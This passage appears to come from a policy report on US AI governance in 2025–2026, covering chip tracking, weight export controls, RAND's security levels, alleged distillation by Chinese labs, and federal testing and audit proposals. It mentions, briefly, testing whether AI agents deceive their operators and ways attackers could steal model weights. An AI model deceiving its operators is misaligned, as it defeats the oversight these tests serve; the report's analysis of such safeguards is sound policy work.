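Nvidia also had reason to fear for its sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept Nvidia's own tracking software. A law requiring tracking would at least bind Nvidia's American competitors too, so none of them could win customers by leaving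 it out, but it would not bind foreign chipmakers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that in technical discussions Nvidia's own representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so the evidence is the recollection of one of the bill's supporters.

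Nvidia's products offer firmer evidence that tracking is feasible, at least when customers cooperate. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate what country the chips are in. A year later Nvidia said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Smugglers' chips are harder to track, because smugglers will not run the software unless the chips need it to work.

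### The smuggling allegations of late 2026

Nvidia announced the new checks three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate. The hearing followed revelations of his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The affair mattered to Congress because Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer, with contracts that Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts at $13.3 billion.

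*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia said it stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, although the government had not blacklisted the company or formally told Nvidia that it needed a license for the sales. Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, therefore wanted the administration to explain why it had not shared its concerns with Nvidia or adopted new rules against smuggling.

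Huang told House investigators in a prepared statement on December 1 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Meeks said that by the end of the 11-hour interview, Huang had agreed that someone had diverted some Nvidia chips there. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He believed this happened after Nvidia sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and maintained that his company had obeyed the law. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

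The allegations helped the chip bills, but Congress had begun work on them much earlier. In July lawmakers had moved to put three of them into the annual defense bill, and Beijing had denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by late September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions.

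Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, first endorsed the bills on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last they needed to go into the defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that bipartisan criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to back the package.

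The allegations support some controls more than others. Location checks could expose smugglers who ship chips to China, but they wouldn't flag American chips in other countries that Chinese developers use remotely. Scott also cited reports of such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

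### The defense bill

On December 8, Representative Mike Rogers released the text of the defense bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate and the president would also have to approve it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that stay in the text usually become law.

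Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the three chip measures a few days before the release.

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access by Chinese companies |
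| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls |

CFi.CN's summary of the US defense bill's released text, *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), lists the 18-month ban on exporting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the tracking requirement, the MATCH Act and licensing of remote access to AI chips.

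Only the Chip Security Act resembles ideas 2 and 3. The other two measures mainly concern exports of chips and chipmaking machines, a subject Muehlhauser deliberately left off his list. The committee's version of the act applies only to chips abroad, so it would not require a company training a dangerous model in the United States to tell the government anything. Officials would know whether a chip abroad was still in the country it was sent to, but not whether its owner was using it to train a frontier model.

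Muehlhauser also wanted on-chip controls to help enforce export rules, so the act serves one of his purposes. Knowing a chip's location is often enough for that. But to oversee AI training, the government would need reports on how chips are used or limits on their connections, which are harder to build and more intrusive.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. The proposal resembles the operating license that CNAS described in 2024, and it is closer to idea 2 than anything in the defense bill. If Foster's bill also covered American data centers, the government could stop a domestic training run by withholding licenses for the chips. Muehlhauser wanted the government to have that kind of control, and Tyler Cowen warned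 against it in 2023.

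## Export controls and security rules for model weights

Chip controls make it harder to train a new frontier model but do little to stop someone from copying an existing one. Three of Muehlhauser's ideas address copying: export controls on frontier models (idea 1), strict security for them (idea 5) and public funding for defensive security research (idea 8). He gave nearly the same reason for all three, to limit the proliferation of dangerous models. The US government created an export control on model weights in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Security at the leading developers is still largely voluntary.

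### Theft and imitation

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the most expensive part of making it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). For $78 million, a thief with the weights could therefore have generated more than 15 trillion tokens, with no developer watching for misuse.

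An attacker could reach the weights through a software flaw, a stolen password, a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. Some tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, a month before Muehlhauser published his list.

In distillation, a company trains a model on answers collected from a stronger one through its API, without breaking into the original developer's systems. If the API also returns the stronger model's reasoning, the company can train on that too. The new model has different weights and may be weaker on subjects the questions did not cover, but it gains abilities for much less than the original developer spent on them.

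Muehlhauser proposed limits on API access but did not specify them. Tyler Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution whether the limits would apply to everyone or only to people who might be Chinese spies.

### How much compute $1 billion bought

Muehlhauser suggested a threshold of $1 billion of compute at April 2023 prices. The number of operations this buys depends on the chip and its price. The table assumes that a developer rents Nvidia chips and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed at 16-bit precision. That maximum is about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second for the A100 and 10^15 for the newer H100.

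| Chip | Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $1 billion | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $2 | 500 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| A100 | $1 | 1 billion | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| H100 | $4 | 250 million | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| H100 | $2 | 500 million | 7.2 × 10^26 |

His threshold was therefore about two to seven times the 10^26 operations that the government later used. It would be higher still if he meant buying the chips. At an assumed $40,000 per H100, including servers and networking but not electricity, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. They could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations a year and would pass 10^27 early in their fourth year.

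### The diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a license to send these weights abroad, unless one of the rule's exceptions applied.

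The bureau feared that advanced models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added the economic argument that the US should not "offshore this critical technology".

According to the National Law Review, the rule could also apply to weights produced outside the United States if the data center that produced them used chips subject to American export controls. A European company that trained a model on Nvidia chips in Europe might therefore have needed an American license to send the weights elsewhere.

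Published weights were exempt. The bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. There is also no value in securing particular copies of a model once anyone can download it, as RAND noted.

This exemption also covered closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model with published weights, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The threshold would therefore have risen each time someone published the weights of a larger model.

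Suppose that the rule was in force and that Anthropic used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Fable 5, a closed model from 2026. Anthropic would have needed a license to put a copy of the weights on a server in India, unless an exception applied. An Indian customer could still have used the model through the API without a license, because the weights would have stayed on Anthropic's servers.

Kimi K3 would have been exempt from the US export control as soon as Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its weights. If Moonshot had used 6 × 10^26 operations to train it, publishing them would also have exempted Fable 5, even though Fable 5's weights were still secret and it might have been the more dangerous model.

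The rule only partly matches the first half of idea 1. Muehlhauser wanted to control exports "to anyone", and publishing a model's weights makes them available worldwide. Cowen asked whether he wanted to ban all open source. Read literally, idea 1 would require a license to publish a frontier model, but Muehlhauser did not discuss open models. There is no documented link between the rule and the list.

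### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not legally end the rule, though many accounts treat it as the end.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had published two versions. In one it said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that the framework would remain in the federal regulations until Commerce completed a new rulemaking. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to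 Congress.

The Commerce Department formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. It also removed category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration thus tried to limit what China could train but dropped the control on exporting finished American models.

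### Open models

Companies that publish or host open models argue that restrictions would hurt customers and competition. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter making this argument, which Nvidia also published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to the letter, open weights make developers, cloud providers and chipmakers compete, which lowers prices. A customer with its own copy of a model can adapt it, keep its data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Both companies also have a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers to run these models.

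The concern about competition predates the letter. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. Few researchers could train a frontier model, but many more could download a model's weights and study it. The agency warned that closed models could further concentrate economic power, but considered the effect of open models uncertain.

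American restrictions would also not bind Chinese developers, so if the US alone restricted publication, customers who wanted an open model could use a Chinese one. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes one reason Chinese developers publish weights: they have limited compute, and publication lets other companies' data centers run their models for customers.

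The main argument for restrictions is that a developer cannot recall published weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Defenders can use open models to find flaws too, but they still have to deliver each fix to millions of computers before an attacker exploits the flaw.

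*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, favoring open release where developers and governments can manage the risks. It calls for public investment in monitoring, evaluating and responding to misuse, without which "even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety". This position depends on identifying which models are too dangerous to publish. The bureau could partly avoid that problem in 2025 because open models were behind the frontier, but Epoch AI found they were getting closer.

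### RAND's five security levels

An export control is of little use if a foreign government can steal the weights. RAND's 2024 study, whose authors included Jeff Alstott, listed 38 ways to attack them, in nine categories. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five kinds of attacker. Eight of the attacks were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states, so a company that prepared only for ordinary hackers could overlook them.

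The study then set out five levels of security, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Require more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights only on servers, and log sensitive access |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
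| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for those serving customers |

RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

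They also argued about limits on how fast data can leave a company's servers. The weights of a frontier model can take up a terabyte or more, and a thief could copy one terabyte in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Sending answers to customers takes much less bandwidth. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the server sends two megabytes per second. A limit at that speed would stretch the theft to almost six days, even if the thief used all the allowed bandwidth, and give the company more time to notice. However, a popular service has far more customers and needs a higher limit, which would make the theft faster. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

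RAND described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules. Their clearest later use was in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. In February 2025, DeepMind matched the security it recommends in the framework to RAND's levels. American lawmakers have used the levels less. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but does not require a particular level of security.

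RAND was connected to Open Philanthropy, but it attributed the study's funding to gifts from unnamed supporters, so it is unclear whether the foundation was one of them. RAND thanked Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, among those who had helped with editing, review or strategy. The study gave companies and lawmakers much more detail about idea 5 than Muehlhauser had, but that does not show that he or the foundation proposed the study.

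### Security duties and research funding

Federal law still has no general security requirement like idea 5. Executive Order 14110 made developers report how they protected their weights, until President Trump revoked it. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders, but did not require developers to do anything. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security requirements for companies that develop or host AI under its contracts. Those requirements could protect some frontier models, but a developer without a defense contract would not have to follow them.

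One argument for legally requiring developers to secure model weights is that they do not bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose better security costs $200 million and prevents a theft that would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales and the public $1 billion in damage from cyberattacks. The developer would lose money by paying for the security, even though society would gain. Making the developer liable for the damage could also give it a reason to pay for security, but only if victims could trace the attacks to the stolen model and the developer could afford to compensate them.

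Idea 8 would lower the cost of meeting such a duty. RAND identified two technologies that needed more work. One was confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it and was not ready for this use in mid-2024. The other was a device that would let a model answer questions without releasing its weights, like those banks use to protect encryption keys. Private companies have some reason to develop both, but a publicly funded design could be open to every developer.

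In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, urged the Trump administration to start "R&D moonshots to solve AI reliability and security". Caleb Watney, who now runs Coefficient Giving's US policy grants, co-founded IFP. The proposal resembles ideas 7 and 8, but there is no documented link between it and a federal program.

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The winning team received $4 million. The contest loosely fits idea 8, since Muehlhauser wrote that even the broadest funding for defensive security would help. But he was most interested in protecting frontier models, and the contest was about software in general.

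### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

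The companies allegedly evaded regional restrictions by buying access through intermediaries called "transfer stations", and cut costs by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route stopped working, their software switched to another. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The diffusion rule would not have prevented this even if Commerce had enforced it, because Moonshot collected the model's answers, not its weights.

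China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The US agencies also consider distillation legitimate in general, but they alleged that the companies had taken restricted capabilities, hidden their identities and broken the developers' terms of use.

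It is less clear how much distillation explains China's progress. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. But neither their advisory nor Anthropic's separate report on campaigns by seven Chinese labs measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

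By a rough calculation, "billions of tokens" is too little data for the main stage of training a model like R1 but could be enough for a later stage. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that, so distillation could not have replaced this stage. The later stages need far less data. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in one of them. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, that is four billion tokens, and a distillation campaign could have supplied all of them. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $60,000.

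Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could have used these two models for later versions, but not for the original R1, which drew worldwide attention to the company after its release in January 2025.

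The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altered answers would make the stolen data less useful, but could also harm innocent customers. If 100 of a developer's 100,000 accounts were distilling its model, a detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 99 distillers and 999 ordinary customers. About 91% of the accounts receiving worse answers would then belong to innocent customers.

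The advisory's text only loosely matches the limits on API access in idea 1, because the agencies recommended precautions but did not require them. A binding rule could require developers to verify customers' identities, but transfer stations, the companies that resell access, exist to hide those identities, so the government would have to regulate the resellers too.

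## Federal testing and outside audits

In idea 6, Muehlhauser proposed strict safety tests for frontier models, some of them conducted by an independent auditor. No federal law requires such tests, but by December 2026 the government was examining some models before release, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Members of Congress had also made several proposals to require tests or audits.

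### Choices in a testing rule

Muehlhauser left most of the design open, including who would choose the auditor and what would happen to a model that failed.

A developer knows its model best and can test it throughout training, but a bad result may delay a product it wants to sell. Government testers have no product to sell, and some have classified knowledge about weapons. An aide to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, suggested dividing the work by subject, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). National security experts might be needed to test whether a model can design a biological weapon, while private testers might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

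Testers also need access suited to what they are checking. Testing a model through the ordinary API shows only what a customer could get it to do. To learn what a thief could do after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. To check a developer's claims about its own tests, they also need internal records. But wider access gives more people the chance to leak something valuable.

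A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good, so a company with a vague plan could pass every year. To judge the plan itself, an auditor needs an outside standard of adequate safety.

If a company only has to publish a failed test result, it can release the model anyway and put up with the criticism. If officials can block the release, the company has more reason to fix the problem, but also more reason to dispute the test or look for a lenient tester.

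### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Executive Order 14110's requirement to report red-team results matches idea 6 only weakly, because the order set no passing score and gave independent auditors no role.

Shortly after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

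The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Developers continued to work with it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) lists CAISI's pre-release evaluations among the existing building blocks of a national system.

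CAISI can test only what developers agree to provide. It also has no statute, so a commerce secretary could close it or change its purpose. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to write the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Cantwell co-sponsored the bill, but her own framework of October 2026 went further, with NIST setting standards for frontier models and continuous testing by the government and outside groups. The framework had no legislative text, and her aide said the penalties were still to be decided.

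### The order of June 2, 2026

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in testing and focused on hacking. He told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model would qualify. If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

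The draft Trump rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) argues that Trump's order follows the same logic as Biden's, because both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public did. But Biden required companies to report their own test results, whereas Trump invited them to hand over the model itself, from which officials can learn much more if the company agrees.

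The two orders also differ in which models they cover. A developer can estimate its own compute but cannot run a classified benchmark, so it depends on the NSA to learn whether a model qualifies. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered.

Levi and colleagues found no penalty in the order for companies that don't take part, though they thought such companies might have more trouble winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That disclaimer applies only to that section, so it does not limit the powers officials have under other laws.

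The administration used such a power ten days later, on June 12. It invoked export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, wrote that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. He called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

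ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for legislation, so it has reason to stress the problem, but the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that summer fits its description.

The government kept the voluntary framework secret, so it did little to clarify the criteria. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about it on August 4. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. They had reason to be, because a company cannot plan a release around terms it has not seen.

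### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The executive order Trump signed that day only directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

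Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

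In idea 6, Muehlhauser wanted an auditor to test models, whereas the accord's auditor assesses a company's controls. An auditor could do much of that by reading logs and interviewing staff, without testing any models.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines. It had agreed on them with the companies through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the terms. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of the board committee.

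An auditor who starts immediately may therefore have to wait a month for the standards. The audit has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the audit took two years.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a company misses a deadline, officials can criticize it or favor its competitors, but they cannot fine it under the accord. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a lawsuit under existing law for misleading investors or customers. The export control action of June 12 was compulsory, but the government had not published any test that Anthropic could have passed to avoid it.

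### Bills that would require tests or audits

Four proposals would create legal duties without requiring a license for every release, as the MONITOR Act would. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the earliest in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) lead two others, the Great American AI Act and the narrower FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing the SAFE AI Act.

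| Proposal | Tester | Trigger | Sanction | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | Does not override them | Introduced September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Developer had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
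| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus tests of revenue and spending | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders | Overrides new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Introduced July 23, 2026, and referred to two committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Outside evaluators, with government evaluators inside companies | Frontier models | Civil penalties and emergency orders | Lets states set stronger rules | Outline, November 2026 |

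The Great American AI Act would do more to reveal risks than to stop them. It would make CAISI a separate agency with $100 million a year and have it license private firms, called independent verification organizations, to judge developers' safety measures. CAISI could fine a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for withholding records. But Bullock found it unclear whether a developer would have to act on a verifier's criticisms. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* also complains that after a bad audit, "the release ships anyway".

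The revenue test left another gap, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train a frontier model without any of these duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the FRONTIER Act fixes this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer that also had over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a threshold that about five companies would meet, it would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

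This closes only part of the gap. A company that spent $5 billion on AI over three years but earned $40 million would have to file the reports but would not need an audit, because audits are required only for companies that meet both the spending and earnings tests. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

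The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets an unusual standard for verifiers to apply. A developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model offers benefits worth $100 billion and has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so a verifier who only compared that figure with the benefits would pass the model. A regulator that accepted at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster would reject it. Much would depend on the Commerce Department's detailed rules and on how verifiers estimated benefits, which developers have an incentive to exaggerate.

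The fine would also be a smaller burden for richer companies. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million daily fine would cost it more than a fifth of its revenue. For a developer with $50 billion a year, the same fine would cost 0.7% of revenue.

In an emergency, the government would have the stronger power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a cyberattack. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, and could renew a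 final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies a clear procedure but take away some of the informal power that the administration used in 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's weaker draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

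The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers less of a model's life cycle. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, the institute Muehlhauser once ran, supports the bill but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally. MIRI fears that a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its release.

The Great American AI Act's plan to override state laws drew the most opposition. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republican Chip Roy called the idea a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrowing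 the preemption. The new federal system might not last, because most of the draft's main provisions would expire after three years, according to the Cato Institute.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "a floor – not a ceiling", in the words of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. Maloy, a Republican, said the bill would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

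All four proposals have sponsors from both parties, but Congress has moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like Schiff, the sponsors will probably have to start again in January.

### Grantees, earlier ideas and Mythos

Open Philanthropy's closest connection to federal testing is the researcher Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded. A team there tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, which was before Muehlhauser published idea 6. The team later became the independent evaluator METR. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Christiano to lead similar work as head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute. This connection does not involve the 2023 list or any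 of the four proposals.

Some other organizations with ties to the foundation publicly promoted or opposed the bills. MIRI, which received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, called the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a great first step but is not known to have helped write it. The Center for Responsible Innovation, another grantee, is the sister charity of ARI, which ran advertisements in Trahan's state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. These positions fit Muehlhauser's statement that his team's grantees often disagree with one another, and they make it unlikely that the Great American AI Act came from a plan by the foundation.

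Young, who wrote the bill on CAISI, had hosted a Horizon fellow in 2023, but nothing connects the fellow with the bill.

Licensed verifiers have a different origin. In April 2023, the month of Muehlhauser's post, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government would set goals and license private firms to pursue them. They had published an earlier version in 2019. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents their proposal as a forerunner of the bill. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board at the time of the 2023 proposal and could have discussed the idea with Clark, but there is no evidence that he passed it to Congress. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet.

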